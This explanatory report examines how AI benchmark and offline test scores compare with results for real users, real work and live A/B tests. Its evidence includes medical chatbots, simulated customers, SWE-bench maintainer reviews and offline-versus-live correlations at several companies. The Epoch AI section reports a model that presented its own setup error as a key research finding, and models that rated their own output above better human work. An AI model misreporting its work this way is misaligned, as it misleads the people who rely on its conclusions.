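In the medical study, the larger drop in performance came after the models had made their suggestions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, yet fewer than 34.5% of people's final answers included one. The advice was mixed, since the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation and only 34% of those were correct. Of the conditions people listed in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

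The scoring also accounts for some of the drop. Bean and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it included any relevant condition, and did not penalise wrong ones. This favours longer lists, and people named only 1.33 conditions on average.

ChatBench measures more cleanly how often people reject a right answer. Among conversations that went wrong on questions the model could always answer alone, the model had given the right answer in 36% of those with GPT-4o and 23% of those with Llama. Most of the loss in ChatBench came earlier, from what people asked. The difference from the medical study makes sense, because a multiple-choice question has one right answer and a maths solution can be checked, whereas someone with a headache may have to choose between several plausible illnesses.

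People also corrected the models' mistakes. When Chang and colleagues had people answer a question alone and then again with a chatbot, the chatbot helped them fix 54% of their wrong answers and led them to change only 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. People using a model also succeeded on some questions that it almost always failed alone, and in nearly half of those conversations the model itself had produced the right answer. People using a model can therefore do better than its score alone would suggest.

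These causes need different fixes. A team can deal with differences in context by testing through the real product. If people leave out information, the model needs to ask for it, as the chatbot in *Towards Better Health Conversations* does. If people can't tell good suggestions from bad ones, more questions won't be enough, and the model has to make fewer bad suggestions or explain better which one fits.

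### Do newer models close the gap?

The models in the medical study date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether people would do any better with them. Even when tested without users, newer models may not give better advice about seeking care. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) gave 22 ChatGPT models 45 cases and asked whether each case needed emergency care, other medical care or none. The best model, o1-mini, got 74% right, and newer models were no better overall.

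Models can also score higher when questions are phrased more naturally. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* compared a chatbot's advice on 60 written cases with doctors' judgements of their urgency. In response, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on messages worded as a patient might write them. The models got 70.1% right, against 63.6% when they had to answer in exam format. The messages were scripted, so the study measured the effect of the format but not what real patients would leave out or misunderstand.

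*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested somewhat newer models with real people in a laboratory. The researchers randomly gave 153 novices either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They had chosen the models for their strong results on biology benchmarks, and added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when those came out. Access to the models made no significant difference to whether novices completed a core set of tasks. Laboratory work also takes practical skill, which a chatbot can't supply, and a trial of this size could miss a modest benefit. Still, this is another case in which high benchmark scores did not lead to a clear gain for the people using the models.

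### Can a simulated user stand in for a person?

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so many agent benchmarks use a simulated user, a language model that plays the customer. One of the best known is τ-bench, in which an agent handles customer requests for an airline and an online shop. The simulated customer gets a written description of what they want, and at the end a program checks whether the company's database is in the correct state.

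Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customer with real people in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 participants work through the 165 tasks with an agent running on GPT-5.2, then compared the results with those from 31 simulators. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

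The simulators were easier to deal with than real customers. They tended to give their name, email address, order number and date all at once, while a person might say only that they needed help with a return. When GPT-4o played the customer, only 1% of its messages were short and 49% were polite, compared with 29% and 15% of people's messages. When something went wrong, people were more likely to get annoyed and blame the agent, while the simulators often calmly suggested another approach. An agent tested with simulators therefore encounters few vague or impatient customers.

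In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that tests with simulated customers understated an agent's success with real people on some tasks and overstated it on others. They chose 18 of the shop tasks, sorted by how often a GPT-4o agent had succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer, and gave them to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants on tasks it had never completed with the simulator, and with 39.0% on tasks it had completed three times out of five.

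Luck could explain part of the result on the hardest tasks, because an agent that fails five times in a row may have been unlucky and would then do better on the next attempt with any customer. That kind of luck is a poor explanation for the fall from 60% to 39%. However, there were only three tasks at each level of difficulty, so one or two unusual tasks could have had a large effect.

| Study | What counts as success | With people | With simulated users |
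|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Agent completes the task | 63.6% | Up to 77.8% |
| Seshadri and colleagues, US participants | Agent completes the task | 45.2% | 50% |
| Bean and colleagues | User names a relevant condition | Under 34.5% | 60.7% |
| Bean and colleagues | User chooses the right level of care | Under 44.2% | 57.3% |

The average is 50% because Seshadri and colleagues chose equal numbers of tasks at each success rate from 0% to 100%. It is close to the 45.2% for people, but the errors on individual groups of tasks are large. Results also differed between people. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, respectively.

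Simulations can also mislead a team about what to fix. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers, but only 24% of those with people. They blamed the user for 62% of the failures with people. The experiment itself may have caused some of the users' mistakes, because participants were acting out written instructions and could forget details, such as which shoes to exchange, that a real customer would be more likely to remember.

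Even the automatic check is open to question, because participants often disagreed with it. In Zhou and colleagues' study, participants said the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the program marked as failures. They were dissatisfied or only partly satisfied with the outcome in 33% of those it marked as successes. The program can't measure whether customers got what they wanted, but customers can't see the database and may miss mistakes in it.

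Better simulators are hard to build. More capable models don't reliably simulate customers more realistically, and when Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people in their study, some of its habits improved but it resembled them less overall. Training on real conversations has worked better in one narrow setting. Chang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on their participants' conversations, then used it to predict how accurate people would be on new questions. Training raised the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy from 0.41 to 0.63 for people using GPT-4o, and from 0.39 to 0.65 for people using Llama. But testing Llama alone, with no simulated user, gave a correlation of 0.61, so the simulator was only slightly better than that after training and much worse before it.

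A simulator that overstates every agent's success could still rank the agents correctly, which is why a company such as Nubank can use simulated customers to screen agents before a live test. The studies on τ-bench don't show whether simulators rank agents correctly, because each study relied mainly on a single agent. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons of agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check that the ranking holds.

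## How do AI agents' test scores compare with their results on real work?

Besides using agents for customer support conversations, companies give them whole jobs, such as fixing a bug or planning an experiment, and judge the finished work. The person judging it often cares about things that an automatic test doesn't check. This difference is easiest to measure in programming, because most software projects already have maintainers who decide which changes go into the code.

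### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified tests AI agents on 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects. The agent edits the project's code, and the edits are checked with tests that came with the original human fix. A score of 60% means that the agent's edits passed the tests for 60% of the problems, but edits that pass may not be good enough for a project to use. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers whether they would accept the agents' fixes.

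METR paid four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 fixes by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The fixes covered 95 of the benchmark's problems. The tests had passed 265 of them, and the other 31, which had failed, were included to check whether the tests reject good code. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written each fix. They reviewed the fixes on GitHub much as they normally would, except that they ignored whether a fix came with new tests, which made the review more lenient.

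The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that their projects had already accepted, and this time they accepted only 68% of them.

METR scored the models relative to that figure, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the models passed the tests on about 56% of problems. Their adjusted score from the maintainers was 24 points lower, and their unadjusted score was 35 points lower.

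The 35-point gap shows how far a test score overstates the share of fixes these maintainers would accept unchanged. The 24-point gap compares the models with human programmers under the same review, and is less certain than METR's margin of error suggests. With only 47 human fixes, chance could easily move the 68% by seven points in either direction, and the margin doesn't include this. Some maintainers may also have recognised the human fixes, which would make the models look worse by comparison.

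Some of the rejected fixes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, even though they passed the tests. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code, because each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a fix after review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the style problems.

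Tests can also be too strict and reject fixes that work. OpenAI warns that this can happen with tests taken from a project's history, because developers wrote them to check one particular fix. METR found a valid fix rejected in only one of the 27 problems for which maintainers reviewed fixes that had failed the tests.

METR's results also show that a higher test score may not carry over to real work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 of the 95 problems and its successor, Claude Opus 4, passed on 60, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of Opus 4's fixes. On many problems, the fixes had gone from failing the tests to passing them with poor code. The next model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed on only 63, and its main improvement was in code quality, which the tests don't measure. GPT-5 passed on 61 but wrote substantially worse code than the Anthropic models.

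The human-written SWE-bench fixes were small, changing about 17 lines on average. METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) used 18 tasks from two large projects, and the human versions averaged more than 500 lines. METR's own staff judged whether each result was ready to merge without substantial extra work. The early-2025 agents often wrote code that worked but lacked adequate tests or had formatting and quality problems. Eighteen tasks are too few for a precise figure, but the problem evidently isn't confined to small fixes.

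Companies' private code may be even harder. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) uses code licensed from real companies, with tasks such as correcting bills or calculating taxes. The top entry, Claude Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code, solved 38.8%. The solutions were never public, so models can't have memorised them. However, the benchmark has only ten tasks, so one unusually hard or easy task could move the score by up to ten points.

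### From better code to faster programmers

Even a fix that a maintainer would accept may not save time. In METR's 2025 randomised trial, which Willison summarised, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use it. The developers thought that AI had sped them up (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*).

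The best models of the time could fix 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified problems on their own, so the slowdown surprised many people, including METR. Some arithmetic makes it less surprising. Suppose a bug takes a developer an hour to fix by hand. The developer first tries an agent, spends some time instructing it and checking its work, and starts again by hand if the result is unusable. If the agent's code is usable half the time, the developer saves 30 minutes on average, so instructing and checking must take less than 30 minutes to be worthwhile. If maintainers would turn down half of the code that passes the tests, only a quarter is usable and the limit falls to 15 minutes. (Unusable code can still be a helpful start, so the real limit is probably a little higher.)

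METR (2026) tried to repeat the trial with late-2025 tools. It estimates that developers from the original trial now took 18% less time with AI (uncertainty range 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis, estimates a speedup of 5% to 25%, depending on the context.

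The trial also lost some of the people and tasks it most needed, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, as the trial required for some tasks. If the developers who stayed away gain the most from AI, the trial understates the benefit. METR thinks late-2025 AI probably did speed up open-source developers, but is redesigning the study because it can't say by how much. Bowley therefore objects to people quoting the 18% as a finding.

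Asking people how much AI helps them is easier than measuring it, but the answers are hard to trust. In a survey, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's staff gave lower estimates of value than any other group. They may have been more cautious because they knew how wrong the developers in the 2025 trial had been.

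Faster programmers don't necessarily release more software. Even if a company's agents complete every task correctly and its programmers submit twice as many changes to the code, releases might rise only slowly, because people must also decide what to build, review the code and check that the parts work together. A programmer can also submit more changes just by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Counting releases would therefore measure how much of the extra coding reaches users, which no test of agents on single tasks could show.

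### Research and office work

Much office work has no equivalent of a software test, so a person has to judge the result. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees.

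The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. But Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work, and the requirements a model met may have been the easy ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing, which could have badly misled a colleague who read only the conclusion.

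Epoch also combines many benchmarks into a single index of ability. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on it and Fable 5.1 scored 164, according to Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The index matched their results on Epoch's own tasks, where they also tied, but it did not reflect the gap between their successors. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the new models roughly tied on the index, but Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on Epoch's tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%.

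None of the six models in that later test met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models also rated their own output above better work by people, so a company that relied on an LLM judge instead of its staff might have missed some of these failures.

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of jobs, with 240 projects from professional freelancers in fields including architecture, animation and data analysis. The projects were worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder. Human graders compare the agent's work with the professional's and count it as a success only if they think a paying client would accept it. When the index came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3%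 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. These are still offline results, because the graders stand in for clients.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed real work delegated by the company's researchers without needing human help. The estimated rate varied widely by type of task. From August to mid-October 2026, it was 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs models for users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

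The summary of Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, says that agents "fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks". This overstates the failure rate, because an agent that finishes after a researcher steps in doesn't count towards the 25% but hasn't necessarily failed. The difference can be large. In OpenAI's September figures, reported by The Rundown AI, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human help.

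As with easy and hard customer requests, a company's overall rate depends on the mix of tasks its staff delegate. OpenAI warns that this could affect its own data, because its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate.

Anthropic's figures may not be comparable with OpenAI's at all, and comparing them would not show whose agents are better. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains that "led" meant completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Claude itself also supplied some of the ratings.

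### Comparisons that exaggerate the gap

The largest published gaps between AI agents' test results and their results on real work are in the length of task they can handle. METR's "time horizon" measures this length by how long a person would need to do the tasks that a model completes with a given reliability, such as 80%. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated time horizons from benchmark results and compared them with figures from inside AI companies. At 80% reliability, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

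Naam is right that a time horizon doesn't describe ordinary work, and METR agrees. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs and that agents do worse on messier ones. But part of the 33-fold difference probably comes from the units, because METR's horizon is closer to the time a newcomer would need than to the time an experienced employee would. If a job takes a newcomer eight hours and an experienced employee two, an agent that can only just manage it would have a horizon of eight hours measured in the newcomer's time and two hours measured in the employee's.

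Naam's benchmark figures are also estimates converted from Epoch's index, not direct measurements of each model on METR's tasks. The choice of an 80% threshold also affects the comparison. Naam's numbers imply that OpenAI's agents reached that threshold only on tasks of about 12 minutes, yet the company's agents finished 46% of tasks of two to four hours. A manager who needs work to be right almost every time should care about the 12-minute figure, while one who can easily check the results and discard the failures may care more about the 46% figure.

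Vendors also quote gaps on their pages without context, such as 25 to 40 points, or a fall from 47% to 11%. These figures are not a sound basis for planning unless the page names the agents, the tasks and the grading method. METR's single set of reviews gave a gap of either 24 or 35 points, depending on the measure used. For agents that use websites, a fair comparison would give the same agents the same tasks on a sandboxed copy of each site and on the live site. If the tasks or agents differ, those differences, rather than the live sites, could explain the gap.

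### Have newer models narrowed the gap?

Agents have clearly become better at real work, by every measure that covers more than one date.

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index, best agent | 2.5% at release | 15.8% about eight months later |
| OpenAI, tasks of two to four hours finished without help | 23% in March 2026 | 46% in October 2026 |
| OpenAI, tasks of four to eight hours finished without help | 13% in March 2026 | 35% in October 2026 |
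| Epoch AI's own tasks, best model's share of requirements met | 65% in October 2026 | 82% in November 2026 |

Some of this improvement may not come from the models. The newer entries on the Remote Labor Index also had better software around them, and OpenAI's researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate. Epoch's results could understate the models' progress, as any test's will if it keeps dropping tasks that models have mastered. The group removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt, and now partly automates that step in its daily work.

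Test scores and real-work results have both risen, so better real-work results alone don't show that the gap has narrowed. METR's maintainer study is the best evidence on this question because it measured both on the same problems. The share of fixes that maintainers would accept rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, so the gap seemed to be widening. But the evidence for that trend is weak. When METR kept only the models that had been the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is indistinguishable from zero. In scikit-learn, one of the three projects, the trend was the opposite.

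The gap on an old benchmark must eventually narrow if agents keep improving, because the test score can't go above 100% while maintainers can still accept more of the agents' work. That would help anyone using the agents, though a harder benchmark could immediately open a new gap. The newest model in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the 24-point gap it found comes from agents more than a year older than the ones programmers use now.

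## Do offline improvements predict live improvements?

A change that raises a test score doesn't always make the product better for users. In the invented shop, telling the agent to list every refund condition gained four points offline but lost six live. To find out how often this happens, a company has to score many changes offline, run an A/B test on each, and compare the two sets of results. Few companies have published such comparisons, and their findings conflict. Booking.com found no link between offline and live gains, Microsoft found weak and uncertain links for GitHub Copilot, and Nubank reports a strong one.

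### Better models, but not more bookings

The travel website Booking.com uses machine learning for tasks such as recommending hotels and choosing which reviews to show. *150 Successful Machine Learning Models* (Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez, 2019) draws lessons from about 150 of these models. Data Science Central's *Surprise* summarises the paper's comparison of 23 models with proposed replacements. The offline score measured how well each model classified or ranked its examples, and an A/B test measured how the replacement changed the share of visitors who made a booking. The correlation between offline and live gains was −0.1. With only 23 comparisons, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.3, so a weak positive link is possible but a strong one is very unlikely.

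Bernardi and colleagues suggest several explanations. A model may already have captured nearly all the available value, so making it more accurate brings in few extra bookings. The old and new models may also agree about most visitors. If they differ for only 5% of visitors, and the new model raises bookings among those visitors by 2%, total bookings rise by 0.1%. Booking.com therefore limits live tests of new models to visitors for whom the models disagree, but that group shrinks as the models improve, which makes any effect harder to detect.

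Another explanation is that the offline target is only a proxy for bookings. For example, one model learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one a customer was viewing. Customers clicked on them, presumably to compare, but having so many near-identical choices made them less likely to book. The researchers also think that very accurate predictions can unsettle people.

A more accurate model may also be slower, and an accuracy score doesn't measure speed. When Booking.com deliberately slowed its pages, Bernardi and colleagues found that about 30% more delay reduced bookings by about 0.5%.

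The models were still worth building, since machine-learning projects tended to bring higher returns than the company's other successful projects. The missing link between offline and live gains concerns further improvements to models that already worked. Some of the most powerful improvements came from changing the task itself, such as learning customers' preferences from guest reviews instead of clicks. An offline score for the old task can't measure the value of such a change.

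Evidence from other companies is mixed. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019) reports that in most studies with both offline and live results, the algorithm with the best offline accuracy was not the most successful with users. It cites eight such studies and only a few that found the opposite. Amazon's product search was also an exception, because offline measures usually identified the better ranking model. The review recommends checking separately for each business whether offline results predict live ones.

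Sometimes the model users get differs from the one tested offline. Pinterest's *Bridging the Gap* describes new models for predicting whether people will act on an advertisement or recommendation, which cut prediction errors by 20% to 45% offline but had neutral or negative results in A/B tests. The engineers found that the live models lacked some of the data used in training, and that parts of the system were running mismatched versions. A team that finds such faults can fix them without changing the offline test.

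### Twenty live tests of a coding tool

GitHub Copilot's inline suggestions offer programmers their next edit as they type, and programmers can accept, dismiss or ignore each one. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Microsoft, 2026) describes replacing three models for this job with one. Working in two phases, the engineers A/B tested 24 candidates on live users. They completed 20 of the tests and stopped the other four early, mostly because the interim results were clearly bad.

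They also had five offline benchmarks. The table gives some of the correlations between the candidates' rankings on a benchmark and on a live result. "Code kept" is the number of characters that programmers accepted and had not undone five minutes later.

| Offline benchmark | What it does | Live result | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation Tests, total score | Replays recorded editing sessions and grades the suggestions | Accepted suggestions | 0.25 | 0.05 |
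| Simulation Tests, total score | Same | Dismissed suggestions | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Augmented HumanEval, multi-line gaps | Removes code and runs tests on what the model writes instead | Code kept | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Output View Kind, number of responses with no edit | Counts the kinds of response a model gives | Code kept | 0.28 | −0.19 |
| Pseudo-Online Evaluation, ratio of acceptances to rejections | Judges suggestions at points where a programmer's earlier response is known | Dismissed suggestions | −0.71 | −0.45 |
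| Qualitative Must-Haves | Checks 19 cases based on known failures | Code kept | Too few results | 0.06 |

The Simulation Tests score rose slightly with accepted suggestions, but much more with dismissed ones. It also rose with the number of suggestions shown (0.52 and 0.65). A model that makes more suggestions will usually have more accepted and more dismissed, so the score may partly reflect how many suggestions a model makes. A team that chose a model by this score alone could have annoyed more programmers.

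The Pseudo-Online Evaluation came closest to what the engineers wanted. They collected moments when a programmer had accepted an earlier model's suggestion, rejected it, or received none. They then had an LLM judge assess the new model's suggestion, given what had happened to the earlier one. Candidate models with a better ratio of judged acceptances to rejections tended to have fewer dismissals in both phases. But the ratio had almost no correlation with code kept in the first phase (0.10) and a negative correlation in the second (−0.24).

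None of these links was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. If a team checks 40 links and none is real, about two will still look significant by luck, so the more links it checks, the stronger each one has to be to count as significant. With ten experiments, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 even if it is the only one the team checks. The estimates were also very uncertain. The 95% interval for the correlation between the Pseudo-Online Evaluation and dismissals in the second phase ran from −0.92 to 0.34. Twenty experiments were therefore too few to show whether the benchmarks could predict live results.

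### The same model with a different editor

Live results for the final Copilot model depended heavily on the software around it. When Microsoft changed only the model, programmers dismissed 12.24% more suggestions than with the system it was meant to replace. In another experiment, Microsoft used the same model but also made four changes to how the editor requested and displayed suggestions, and programmers dismissed 10.06% fewer. A test of the model alone would have given the same prediction for both experiments, so it would have been wrong about one of them.

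However, neither the rise nor the fall is statistically significant after a strict correction for the 12 outcomes Microsoft measured in each experiment. This method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by 12, lowering it to about 0.004. The p-values (how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large) were 0.049 for the rise and 0.045 for the fall.

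An experiment that changed only one feature of the editor gives much better evidence. Suggestions that programmers had ignored sometimes reappeared in a different form. When Microsoft stopped this, dismissals fell by 22.40% with the model unchanged, a result that is still clearly significant after the correction. The change in accepted suggestions was not significant.

Microsoft's results also show how an offline comparison can use the wrong baseline. On multi-line gaps in code, the new model scored 82.3% offline and the previous editing model 75.9%. Yet when Microsoft changed only the model in live use, programmers kept 11.56% less code, a drop that was only just significant after the correction. The previous editing model had worked alongside a second model that specialised in completing code, and the offline comparison left that second model out. This may explain the different results,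 since the new model could have been better than the old editing model alone but worse than the two together. An offline test meant to predict an A/B test should compare the same two systems.

Live measures missed some problems too. Microsoft staff noticed that a model was putting correct code in the wrong place, often one or a few lines away. Neither the existing benchmarks nor the A/B tests had revealed this, and the team created the Qualitative Must-Haves benchmark in response. A disappointing correlation can therefore come from flaws in the live measure as well as in the offline test.

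### A strong link at Nubank

Gupta and colleagues compared offline and live results for versions V0 to V10 of Nubank's card-delivery agent. They measured how often each version failed the LLM judges' checks offline and how satisfied customers were in live use. The satisfaction score, which runs from −100 to 100, came from a survey that asked customers right after a support conversation how likely they were to recommend the service.

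Versions with lower failure rates had higher satisfaction. V8 and V10 had failure rates about 20 to 25 points below V0's and the largest gains in satisfaction, up to 37 points. V6 barely improved on V0 offline, and its satisfaction score hardly changed either. Gupta and colleagues call the correlation strong, though they give no coefficient, and conclude that this way of working "reliably predicts production impact".

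Their evidence supports a narrower claim, because the versions they compared had different capabilities. V0 could only search help articles and pass customers to a human, while later versions could track and replace cards. An agent that can replace a lost card will probably fail fewer checks and please more customers, and most engineers could predict this without a test. The comparison can't show whether a small wording change that cuts failures by two points would help customers.

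Later versions also detected frustrated customers and passed them to a human sooner, which alone could have raised the agent's satisfaction score. This probably isn't the main reason the score rose, because the share of customers who got help without a human increased by 29 percentage points.

Nubank also used the offline scores to drop unpromising versions, so nobody knows how customers would have reacted to them. An offline test could wrongly reject half of a team's good ideas and still predict live results very well for the ones that reached customers. Dropping versions doesn't necessarily exaggerate the correlation, and could even weaken it by leaving versions that are more alike.

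The switch from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 gives a cleaner comparison, because little else changed. The GPT-5 version, which did better with customers, also failed less often on every offline check except conciseness. This is encouraging, but it is only one pair of versions.

Nubank's other agents show that the size of an offline gain is a poor guide to the size of the live gain.

| Nubank agent | Fall in offline failures | Gain in satisfaction score |
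|---|---|---|
| Card delivery | About 20 to 25 points | 37 points |
| Debt management | 3.5 points | 40 points |
| Credit limit | 15 and 11 points on two checks | 4.5 points |

The card-delivery agent gained roughly 1.6 points of satisfaction for every point its failures fell. At that rate, the debt agent would have gained about 6 points, but it gained 40. The credit-limit agent would have gained about 20, but it gained 4.5. Each agent has its own checks, so a point on one agent's test isn't equivalent to a point on another's. All five agents that Nubank describes improved both offline and live, but these were the versions it had chosen to deploy.

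### Can a language model pick the winner?

Some researchers have asked a language model to predict which change will win an A/B test, instead of running a benchmark. *A/B Agent* (Jiang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tried this with changes to the recommendation system of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. An LLM judge scored each proposed change on several qualities, and the researchers compared the scores with the results of A/B tests.

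The "correctness" score, which covers technical soundness and relevance to the task, had a correlation of 0.742 with the live result. Changes that improved the main business measure scored 7.33 on average, against 3.33 for those that made it worse. In a random pair with one change from each group, the change that improved the measure would have the higher score about 88% of the time.

That is a much stronger link than Booking.com's, but Jiang and colleagues don't state how many changes it rests on. They also report correlations for five kinds of score, and the one for correctness is the highest (the overall score reached 0.668). A score for how completely a proposal covered its implementation, evidence and risks had a correlation of 0.527 with the live result, perhaps because careful engineers have better ideas. But if staff wrote or expanded some of the descriptions after the A/B test, they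 may have documented the winners more thoroughly, which would give the judge information that wouldn't be available before a test.

Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, got a far weaker result with web pages. An AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, looked at screenshots of the old and new versions of a page from 330 real A/B tests and chose a winner. Its agreement with the actual winners was 0.141 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A more expensive model did no better. Dooskin works for Squoosh, which sells this kind of prediction, but reports many results that count against the company's product.

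The tests came from a marketing agency's catalogue, in which the new page had won 76% of the time. Companies build new pages that they expect to win, and agencies like to show off their successes. Always choosing the new page would be right about 76% of the time on this catalogue. A vendor that advertises 76% accuracy on such tests may be selling nothing useful, since a company that already plans to launch its new page learns nothing from a judge that always approves it.

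Dooskin recalculated the statistics and found that 44% of the recorded winners came from tests without a statistically significant difference. On the significant tests alone, the judge's kappa was 0.108, and the uncertainty range included zero. The judge agreed more with the labels from the non-significant tests. If those labels were only noisy, it should have agreed with them less. Dooskin's explanation is that the model's judgments reflect the same ideas about good web design as the agency's, so the two agree about which page should have won.

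The judge looked more useful when it could decline to answer. Dooskin had it vote many times on each pair of pages and kept only the cases with a clear majority, about half of the total. On significant tests, kappa rose to 0.311. But Dooskin had tried several cut-offs, and a stricter version, which required a unanimous vote, failed when tried on 109 fresh tests. The judge was unanimous on 33 of them and right on 25 of those (76%). Always choosing the new page would have been right 31 times. The judge chose the old page six times and was wrong every time. These 33 cases are too few to settle the matter, but they show that a judge with no skill can still have a respectable accuracy figure.

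On all 31 tests where the judge had also been unanimous in an earlier run, it made the same choice again. Similarly, fifteen human experts agreed with one another fairly often (a kappa of 0.53) but picked the real winners no better than chance. Asking the same model again, or asking more people with the same training, may therefore increase confidence without adding much information.

### Why the findings differ

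Much of the disagreement could come from the size of the changes. Two hypothetical companies have equally good offline tests. At both, each point gained offline brings half a point live on average, and everything else, including chance in the A/B test, typically moves the live result by three points. The first company tests big changes, whose offline gains typically vary by ten points, so the correlation between its offline and live gains is about 0.86 (5 ÷ √(5² + 3²)). The second makes small edits, whose offline gains typically vary by one point, so its correlation is only about 0.16 (0.5 ÷ √(0.5² + 3²)).

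Nubank resembles the first company, because it turned an agent that could only search and transfer into one that could replace a card. Booking.com and Copilot are closer to the second, because their teams were trying to improve products that already worked well. The Kuaishou result also fits this pattern, because the losing changes scored so low on average that some were evidently poor ideas.

How well an offline test predicts live results also depends on what it measures. Nubank's engineers wrote checks for particular failures in their agent's conversations, such as not looking up the delivery data. Microsoft built the Pseudo-Online Evaluation from programmers' real decisions, and it was the most promising of the five benchmarks. But it was poorly linked to how much code programmers kept, which shows that a test built around one live outcome may not predict another. Booking.com trained its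 similar-hotels model to attract clicks, and it did, but clicks turned out to be the wrong outcome to aim for.

The offline test also has to include the parts of the product that affect the result. Nubank's judges graded whole conversations, including the agent's tool use. Several Copilot benchmarks mostly measured the model's suggestions, but the editor controlled when and how programmers saw them. At Pinterest, even a perfect offline test of the model would not have predicted live results until the live system supplied the right data.

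Nobody has tested these explanations by varying one factor and holding the others fixed. A company could do part of this with its past results, by calculating the correlation separately for large and small changes. It could also occasionally give a very small share of users a version that failed the offline test but seems harmless. Without some results from such versions, the company can measure how often its offline test passes bad changes, but not how often it rejects good ones.

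## When can a team release a change on offline results alone?

An A/B test can take a week or more, so a team that edits its agent often would like to skip the test when a change clearly does well offline. How safe that is depends on how well offline gains have predicted live gains for the team's own product. Few teams have the records to check this, and many still judge changes mainly by having people read the outputs.

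### How teams decide now

Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or pilot use and surveyed people who build such agents (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2025). The survey covered 86 such agents, but only 31 respondents described how they evaluated theirs. Of those 31, about 74% relied on people to check outputs, 52% used an LLM judge and 42% used fixed rules (respondents could choose more than one method).

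Most of the 20 interviewed teams had no offline score on which to base a release. Fifteen had no benchmark and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. Teams in regulated fields had no public data to build a test from, and some spent months collecting and labelling their own. One company's clients each had their own tools, so a single test set would not have suited them all. For an agent that handles insurance approvals, the first sign of a mistake may be a financial loss or a delay for a patient.

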